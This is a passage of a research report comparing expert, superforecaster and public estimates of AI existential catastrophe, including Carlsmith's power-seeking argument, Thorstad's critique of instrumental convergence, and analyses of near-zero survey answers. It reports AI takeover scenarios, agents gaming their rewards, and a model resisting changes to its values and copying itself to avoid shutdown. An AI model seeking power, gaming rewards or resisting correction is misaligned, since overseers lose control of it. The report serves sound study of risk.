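These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants began from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

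The sceptics also expected slow change, so they placed much of the danger after 2100. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

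Rosenberg and colleagues use an example to show what a fairly informative event would do to a sceptic's forecast. The sceptic starts at 1% and thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 1%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The reassuring result lowers the forecast by a factor of about 2.5. A sceptic who started at 0.12% would need about eight separate results of the same strength to reach 1 in a million.

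Many of the sceptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. These comments make it hard to use the group's 0.12% as support for ignoring the danger.

### Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's argument

A forecast can also break the path to catastrophe into steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a report that AI systems might seek power in ways their designers did not intend and end up permanently in control. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions.

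The superforecasters first worked alone and then discussed the questions on a shared platform. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final medians from May 2023. The table adds the running product, the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
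|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that look attractive anyway | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
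| Power-seeking systems permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's first three premises are that people will be able to build such systems, will have an incentive to do so, and will find it hard to keep them from seeking power. The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice the 21% implied by Carlsmith's numbers. The superforecasters' final figure is lower than his because they thought that these systems would probably not cause enormous damage, and that even if they did, humans would very probably keep or regain control.

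Carlsmith points out that the last premise is partly a question of ethics. Someone could think that humans might lose control permanently and still believe the resulting future would be good. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, the product of their estimates would have been about 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Their median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises, or 0.7 orders of magnitude higher. The two figures estimate nearly the same thing, but multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the forecasters' individual products. The survey also asked about another possible problem, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people judge each step too much in isolation and forget that the world is already dangerous if the first four premises are true.

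Estimates were again higher for longer periods. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4%.

The very lowest individual answers call for caution, because a small number sometimes means only that a person thinks something is very unlikely. Good Judgment's data listed one reviewer as answering 0.01% to several questions, but after reading the written review, Carlsmith replaced these entries with others, such as "less than 0.5%" and "no answer".

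Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because he did not find the reviewers' arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions.

### The 2026 figures from LEAP

The institute's newer project, LEAP, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A LEAP median can therefore hide a wide range of views, as the XPT medians do.

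The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The scenario medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the middle column, in which experts assumed neither scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

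| AI catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for the later dates. Even their lowest figure, 0.08%, is about 1 in 1,250. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for these questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether superforecasters have become more or less sceptical since 2022.

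It does report forecasts for smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Good Judgment's superforecasters had also been more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps and much less worried about the final ones. In both studies, superforecasters thought serious trouble with AI was quite likely but gave low probabilities to outcomes in which humanity loses control or most people die.

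The XPT and LEAP figures do not form a trend, because they come from different groups answering different questions. The XPT's best-known number, 0.38%, is for extinction and assumes nothing about the speed of progress. LEAP's scenario figures are for AI catastrophe, which has a much lower threshold. The 26-fold difference between the XPT's 0.38% and LEAP's 10% is therefore not evidence that the estimated danger rose by that much in four years.

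The most comparable figures in the two studies are the experts' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 that didn't assume a particular scenario, which were 12% in the XPT and 5% in LEAP. The difference may reflect who was recruited rather than a change in opinion, because the studies used different experts and the XPT drew heavily on the effective altruism community.

If superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, their risk estimates may have risen too. In the XPT's follow-up survey, their median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. However, faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of extinction, since most of the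 superforecasters' scepticism was about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

The institute also collects forecasts from AI models, which it says matched superforecasters on its own forecasting benchmark in July 2026. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of AI catastrophe from four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The lowest is about twice the XPT superforecasters' median for the same date. Matching superforecasters on the benchmark only weakly supports these forecasts, because the benchmark uses questions whose answers people can check within a reasonable time.

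## How low do sceptical economists and other named sceptics go?

The philosopher David Thorstad has put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. That is a fifth of the XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, although his estimate covers a wider range of outcomes and 40 more years. Other well-known sceptics' views are harder to compare with these figures. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said AI is less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid, but without naming a date, and economists often express their doubts as forecasts of modest growth.

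### Thorstad's 1 in 5 million

Thorstad gave the number in a review of Carlsmith's report, which Good Judgment's superforecasters also assessed later. Reviewers were asked to give rough subjective probabilities on a form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith published the answers of those who agreed to publication in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which now covers twelve people.

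Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Thorstad's running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that look attractive anyway | 40% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
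| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 0.0045% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The full multiplication is

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00000022,

or about 0.00002%. Carlsmith's own numbers give about 5%, some 230,000 times more.

Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build such systems by 2070. Most of the gap between their totals comes from two other premises, the difficulty of avoiding power-seeking and permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith gave each 40%, while Thorstad gave them 0.1% and 0.5%, which are 400 and 80 times lower. Changing only the 0.1% to 40% would make Thorstad's total about 1 in 11,000. Using Carlsmith's numbers for both premises would make it about 0.7%, which is higher than the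 XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100.

Thorstad gave reasons for both low numbers in his review. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that any loss of human control would be permanent. But it is hard to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100 on a form that asks for rough probabilities, and here that difference changes the final answer by a factor of ten.

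Thorstad has also said that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should frighten people deeply, and that most critics of the focus on existential risk need to argue for a lower figure.

### Would AI systems want that much power?

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and continued existence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

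The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

One defence of the claim is that training will produce agents with bad goals, as it already has in many small cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough. An AI system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow humanity. He also thinks that systems trained on text from nearly every area of human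 knowledge are much less likely to make such crude mistakes than simple agents in games.

To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no, and it included sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because a system can describe the right choice in a conversation and act differently elsewhere. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted changes to its values. But resisting correction is much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity, so the experiment doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

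Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning rewards to situations favour keeping options open. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a building and stay in one of two rooms. It values these three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Most orders lead the agent to avoid shutdown, because one of the rooms ranks first in four of the six possible orders.

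In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the building still has two rooms, the agent's favourite outcome is in Dreamland under ten-twelfths of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would walk into harmless confinement and stay there. Thorstad sympathises with the objection that an intelligent agent would see the ten states as practically the same, but this objection also undermines the original argument, which depended on counting states.

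Thorstad also questions what we can infer from the count about any actual agent. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more swaps that favour crime. The number of such swaps doesn't make it likely that he could easily have become a criminal. Thorstad argues that, similarly, a reasonably well-trained AI system doesn't become dangerous just because many dangerous goals are mathematically possible.

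These objections are a good reason to doubt that anyone has proved Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But assigning an unproved claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes a further judgement, which the 2026 paper isn't meant to supply. A reader who agreed with every objection might still give the third premise a probability of 10%, which would make Thorstad's total about 1 in 45,000.

### Many steps, and people who react

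Most of the other reviewers were far less sceptical than Thorstad. Their answers ranged up to more than 77%, at least 3.8 million times his figure. These were the next lowest:

| Reviewer | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | under 0.001% | Accidents, including some from human misuse, may serve as warnings and lead to corrections |
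| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 0.4% | Advanced AI may take longer; it may be easy to select systems that don't seek power |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, writer on AI | 0.5% | Advanced AI may take longer; people can correct faulty systems, and the remaining faults are probably subtle |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | Advanced AI may take longer; learning to build it may require understanding its goals |
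| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early failures would probably prompt people to fix the problem |

The anonymous computer scientist's estimate may be unreliable, because Carlsmith noted that this reviewer might have misunderstood the final premise. Among the named reviewers, Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, and the next lowest is 20,000 times as high.

Some of this scepticism comes from the structure of the argument. If six steps must all happen and each has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 53%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 10% each it is 1 in a million. A person can therefore reach an extremely low estimate without thinking that any single step is nearly impossible.

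Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the highest probability, thought that humanity survives only if many things go right, so the argument for survival needs a long list of premises, rather than the argument for catastrophe. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who put the risk at 30%, similarly thought that listing steps towards catastrophe encourages people to treat safety as the default. He wanted reviewers to describe what a successful outcome would require.

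Both ways of dividing up the future can be valid if people estimate the conditional probabilities properly and avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. Thorstad gives a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment if powerful AI systems have already sought power and done great damage, which is a strong claim about how well people would recover.

Several other sceptics also expect people to recover. Aschenbrenner thought people could fix problems fairly easily unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems deceived people together. He expected people to have better cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems, with no single system in charge. He also thought serious accidents would give everyone a reason to act before the problems became impossible to fix.

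The worried reviewers doubted that suitable warnings would come. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk at 65%, saw many ways they might not. Soares thought only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to cause a frightening accident but weak enough that people could stop them. He also expected governments and companies to respond badly to any warnings.

The XPT's sceptics emphasised how physically difficult it would be to kill everyone. That difficulty gives less support to Thorstad's number, because an AI system could permanently disempower people without killing them all.

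### LeCun's asteroid

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton have both warned of existential danger from AI, but LeCun disagrees. Lists of personal estimates put his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe at under 0.01%. Growiec and Prettner use that figure in a table but describe his view in their text as "a confident 0%".

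The lists give LeCun's asteroid comparison as the explanation for the 0.01% figure, so someone may have derived the number from his remark rather than recording one he chose. But a common estimate of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction this century is about 1 in a million. If LeCun accepts that estimate and means the same period, he would put the probability of AI extinction below 0.0001%, which is 100 times lower than the limit on the lists.

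The upper limit on LeCun's probability depends on which asteroid estimate is used. The XPT superforecasters gave 0.0043% for extinction from all natural causes by 2100. Using that as a ceiling for asteroids would also limit his probability for AI to 0.0043%, a little under half of 0.01%. His actual probability could be far below any of these limits.

LeCun's other statements are clearer about his reasons than about his probability. He has called a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly improves far beyond human control, "utterly impossible", but someone who agrees might still think that people could lose control gradually. He also argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept this and still expect a machine to protect itself, because it can't achieve most goals if someone switches it off.

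In a more moderate remark, which appears in the comments on a forum post by jai, LeCun says that making superhuman AI safe is "eminently doable" and that the remaining risk will be worth the benefits, "like driving, flying, or paying online". Driving kills many people every year, so the comparison suggests that he expects limited accidents that other people can learn from. It is hard to turn that expectation into a probability of extinction.

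He has been blunter in interviews. Fortune (2023) reported that he disagreed with warnings that superintelligence could threaten civilisation, and PC Gamer quotes him calling the idea of AI growing powerful enough to threaten people "complete B.S." Fortune (2026) reported that in May he called predictions of mass unemployment "extremely destructive" and told people not to listen to company bosses who make them, because those bosses have an interest in making their products seem powerful. Those comments were about jobs, so they don't update the asteroid comparison.

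LeCun's limit doesn't fully meet this report's standard for a credible estimate, because it gives no date and doesn't make clear exactly what event it covers. The same is true of the 0% that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave in 2024. In 2023 the software engineer Grady Booch compared the danger to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into one corner and suffocate him. He surely didn't intend that as a precise estimate, but taken literally it is a decimal point followed by more than 10²⁵ zeros, far below Borel's limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

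Others call the risk small without giving a number. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has described extinction as "pretty unlikely" but rated the chance of an AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 as fairly high. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so such a disaster would not count as an AI catastrophe in the forecasting studies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI as Normal Technology*, reject probability estimates for AI catastrophe because they think too little evidence supports them, so their position shouldn't be recorded as an estimate of zero.

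### Economists who expect more of the same

According to Growiec and Prettner, economists often think that the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are both greatly exaggerated. They cite the Nobel laureates in economics Daron Acemoglu and William Nordhaus as holding views close to a scenario called "more of the same", in which AI remains a useful tool for particular tasks. Acemoglu's work implies only a small to moderate increase in growth.

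A growth forecast can't be read as a probability of extinction, because an economist might expect AI to add little to output over the next decade and still think that much more powerful systems could arrive by 2100. Carlsmith received a review from an academic economist who specialises in AI, but the economist declined to make it public.

Growiec and Prettner offer a way to see how far economic doubts can lower the risk. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they use four probabilities:

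- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄ is the probability that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

The probability of doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

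*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The first product covers a takeover by AI with bad goals. The second covers a takeover that begins well and later goes wrong. Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that roughly reproduce various published estimates, including these three:

| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result | Estimate it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | Bengio, 20% |
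| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | XPT superforecasters, 0.38% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | LeCun, under 0.01% |

For the LeCun row, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0000995,

or just under 1 in 10,000. Multiplying all four probabilities together would give 1 in 2 million, about 200 times less. That would be wrong, because *p*₄ belongs to a second route to disaster and is not an extra condition on the first.

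Growiec and Prettner warn that the inputs are only illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to the people named. LeCun has not said that he gives transformative AI a 50% chance, or that a takeover would then have a 1% chance. The table therefore shows one of many sets of beliefs that would produce his number, and adds no evidence for it. Keeping *p*₁ at 50% and lowering each of the other three probabilities from 1% to 0.1% would give the 1 in a million suggested by the asteroid comparison.

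The superforecaster row also mixes two events, because the XPT figure was for extinction alone while the formula includes permanent disempowerment. The formula covers only disasters that follow an AI takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse by people would add to the total.

Doubting that transformative AI will arrive doesn't by itself lower the probability of doom very much. Suppose an economist who expects existing trends to continue gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving but, having no idea what would happen afterwards, answers 50% to the other three questions. The probability of doom is then about 1.9%. To lower it to 1 in 10,000 without changing the other answers, the economist would have to put the chance of arrival at about 1 in 3,750. The very lowest estimates require confidence about what happens after powerful AI exists, as well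 as doubt that it will arrive.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the risk of AI catastrophe, and find that large payments are worthwhile even when the probability is low. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

That last result depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that a large enough economic boom can outweigh the risk of extinction if the benefits of extra consumption have no upper limit. Growiec and Prettner report that the planner would still pay a remarkable amount for safety in that case. Their planner uses no cutoff, but one who used Buffon's 1 in 10,000 would pay nothing to reduce the risk in the LeCun row.

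## What share of respondents answer zero or nearly zero?

About 9% of XPT participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0 or less than 1 in a million, including the 4% of all participants who answered exactly 0. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 25% answered 0% for the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run.

The AI researchers gave many more zeros than the superforecasters in the XPT, even though the researchers' median was 5% and the superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.38%. This is odd, even though the two questions covered different outcomes and periods. It is probably partly due to how people filled in the two forms.

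### Individual answers in the XPT

Of the 163 participants who estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, seven answered exactly 0. The other 156 answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to about 92%. Among the 88 superforecasters alone, the highest answer was roughly 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one, which is about the same range as for the whole group.

The table shows where the non-zero answers fell. It converts each yearly risk *r* into a total risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using the formula 1 − (1 − *r*)⁷⁸.

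| Position among the 156 non-zero answers | Risk per year | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1.06 million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

Five per cent of the 156 positive answers, or about eight, were below 1 in a million. Adding the seven zeros makes about 15 out of 163, or 9.2%. This count leaves out anyone who answered exactly 1 in a million, an obvious round number, so the share at or below that level may be somewhat higher.

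Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, so 6.8% of superforecasters answered 0, compared with about 1.3% of everyone else. This is only weak evidence that superforecasters are more inclined to answer 0. If seven participants were picked at random, at least six would be superforecasters about 9% of the time.

Near-zero answers were far more common for earlier dates. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million, so at least half of them gave that number or a lower one. However, one superforecaster's initial forecast in the tournament was 21.9%.

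### Shares below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs

Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's figure of 1 in 144,768 are both higher than 1 in a million, so at least 9% of the XPT answers for 2100 were below both. The published summary figures don't give the exact share below each, but they set some limits on those shares.

At least nine of the 88 superforecasters, or about a tenth, were more sceptical than Thorstad, who estimated 1 in 5 million. If all eight of the very small positive answers came from superforecasters, then 14 of them (16%) gave near-zero answers.

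The confidence interval around the superforecasters' median puts an upper limit on the share who answered below Buffon's cutoff of 0.01%. The interval's lower end was 0.10%, and in a group of 88 the lower end falls near the 35th-lowest answer. So at most about 35 superforecasters, or 40%, answered below 0.10%, and the share below 0.01% can't be larger than that.

The AI experts' lowest answers were less spread out. All but two of the 29 answered between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The tournament also included 15 experts on existential risk in general. Their answers varied by only one or two orders of magnitude around a median of 4.75%, so probably none was below Buffon's cutoff.

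| Group | Near-zero answers | Below 1 in 144,768 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | about 10% to 16% | about 10% to 40% | about 10% to 40% |
| AI experts (29) | at most 7% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| General existential risk experts (15) | probably none | probably none | probably none |
| All participants (163) | about 9% | 9% to under 50% | 9% to under 50% |

These limits are wide, but they show that most of the near-zero answers came from superforecasters, so someone who cites such answers from the XPT can't easily claim that AI experts share them.

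Readers can count the exact shares using the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public collection of the anonymised forecasts and analysis code. The institute warns that recording errors on the tournament platform led it to exclude a handful of valid forecasts, and that rerunning the code gives slightly different results from its original report. A new count might therefore differ by a person or two, a noticeable change when there are only seven zeros.

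### Zeros among AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In one question, respondents assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

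In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 0%, about 27% gave it more than 0% but less than 10%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. The median was 5% and the mean was 14%. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016.

| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, 2022 | Share of respondents |
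|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% |
| 10% or more but below 50% | 39% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

About 140 of the 559 researchers who answered the question are in the top row. The question required them to assume that such powerful machines will exist, so doubts about that can't explain their zeros. It also set no deadline, whereas the XPT question only covered the period up to 2100. Both features should have made zeros rarer than in the XPT, yet zeros were almost six times as common.

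The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median estimate for the worst outcome was again 5%, while the mean fell to 9%. Of the respondents, 58% gave that outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

Grace and colleagues also found that 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both the "extremely good" and the "extremely bad" outcome. The other 36% typed 0 for at least one of them, so at most 36% typed 0 for "extremely bad". The true share is lower if some of these people ruled out only the "extremely good" outcome. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, from which the exact share could be calculated.

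Most respondents who were optimistic about AI did not rule out disaster. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

Every respondent who completes ESPAI gets a second question about outcomes as bad as extinction, which provides a check on low answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person receives one of three versions at random. The most common version in 2023 asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. For this question, respondents typed one number and didn't have to balance it against other outcomes.

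*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who received that version. The median was the same as for the five-outcome question, but the mean was almost twice as high. The released data could show how many people typed 0 for "extremely bad" and then gave a positive probability of extinction or disempowerment a few questions later. Anyone who did so almost certainly rounded their first answer to 0.

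Results from other years add little information about zeros. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 AI researchers a similar five-outcome question and found a median of 2% for the worst outcome. AI Impacts has published results from a 2024 round of ESPAI under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but its short announcement doesn't include the share of zeros.

People who see no danger may be less willing to take such surveys. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 responded, and 15% in 2023. To limit this problem, AI Impacts offered most respondents $50 and described the topic in general terms, without mentioning AI risk. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found no sign of strong bias, although researchers in industry were less likely to take part. The comparison used facts such as gender, region and citation counts, so it could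 not show what non-respondents thought about extinction.

Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. One explanation is that some of the low answers came from people who had never considered the question in detail. Another is that people who think the danger is zero have little reason to spend time on it.

### Disagreement that isn't a zero

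In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology, which studies how computers process human language. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 participants agreed and 64% disagreed.

This does not mean that 64% of the field would answer zero. Respondents were not asked for a probability, and people use the word "plausible" differently. One researcher might call a 2% chance plausible, while another might reserve the word for chances above 20%. A superforecaster who puts AI extinction at 0.38% could also reasonably disagree with the statement. Others may have disagreed because they expect the danger to come from people misusing AI rather than from decisions that AI systems make.

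If everyone answered consistently, at most 64% of the participants considered such a catastrophe impossible, because anyone who held that view should have disagreed. The true share could be far smaller. The participants were only about 5% of the 6,323 researchers the survey was meant to cover.

When Rethink Priorities surveyed the public in 2023, 46% called extinction from AI within 50 years "not at all likely". This was the lowest option, so it probably covers small probabilities as well as zero.

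### What a typed zero can mean

Taken literally, a probability of 0 means that the event can't happen and, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, that no evidence could make it more likely. Suppose somebody puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and then sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Their new probability is about 1 in 1,000. Somebody who starts at 0 would have to stay at 0 even after AI had killed nine-tenths of humanity, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

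Hardly anyone who types 0 can mean this. The other XPT answers support that reading, because participants also typed 0 for dangers that nobody thinks are physically impossible:

| Extinction by 2100 from | Answers | Exactly 0 | Share | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 3.2% | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 4.3% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 6.2% | 8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 5.7% | 6 |

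Five superforecasters gave a probability of 0 to human extinction from any cause, though they surely knew that large asteroids have hit the Earth and could do so again. There were more zeros for natural causes than for AI, so an answer of 0 may reflect how a person handles tiny numbers more than what they think of AI.

A respondent who answers zero most likely means "too small to bother with". How small that is depends on the survey form. If people round to whole percentages, 0% covers everything up to 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times Buffon's cutoff and higher than the XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction. A researcher who typed 0 for "extremely bad" could therefore hold the same view as a typical superforecaster. ESPAI's five-outcome question encourages this rounding because the answers have to add up to 100%.

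Rounding to whole percentages is less likely in the XPT. One participant entered 1 in 100 billion, so people with very low estimates did not have to enter 0. Participants also had four months to think about their numbers. A zero in the XPT is therefore better evidence of an extremely low estimate, although it is unclear whether the person would have said 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion if pressed.

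A zero can also be a protest rather than an estimate. Someone who rejects such probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, might type 0 to get past a form that requires a number. In the 2023 ESPAI, the five-outcome question was the only one respondents could not skip, so anyone who objected to it had to invent five numbers or abandon the survey. The extinction question was optional, so a protester could leave it blank.

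### How zeros change a summary

Analysts can keep zeros, leave them out or replace them with a small positive number. The choice matters most for the geometric mean, which some researchers prefer for forecasts that span many powers of ten. The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product. For answers of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, it is 1 in 1,000. If a fourth person answers 0, the product and the geometric mean are both 0, whatever the other three answers are.

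The XPT forecasts of AI extinction show how large the effect can be. The table gives averages of the yearly risk under four treatments of the seven zeros.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Replace each with 1 in a million by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0038% |
| Replace each with 1 in a quadrillion by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0016% |
| Keep them as 0 | 0.115% | 0 |

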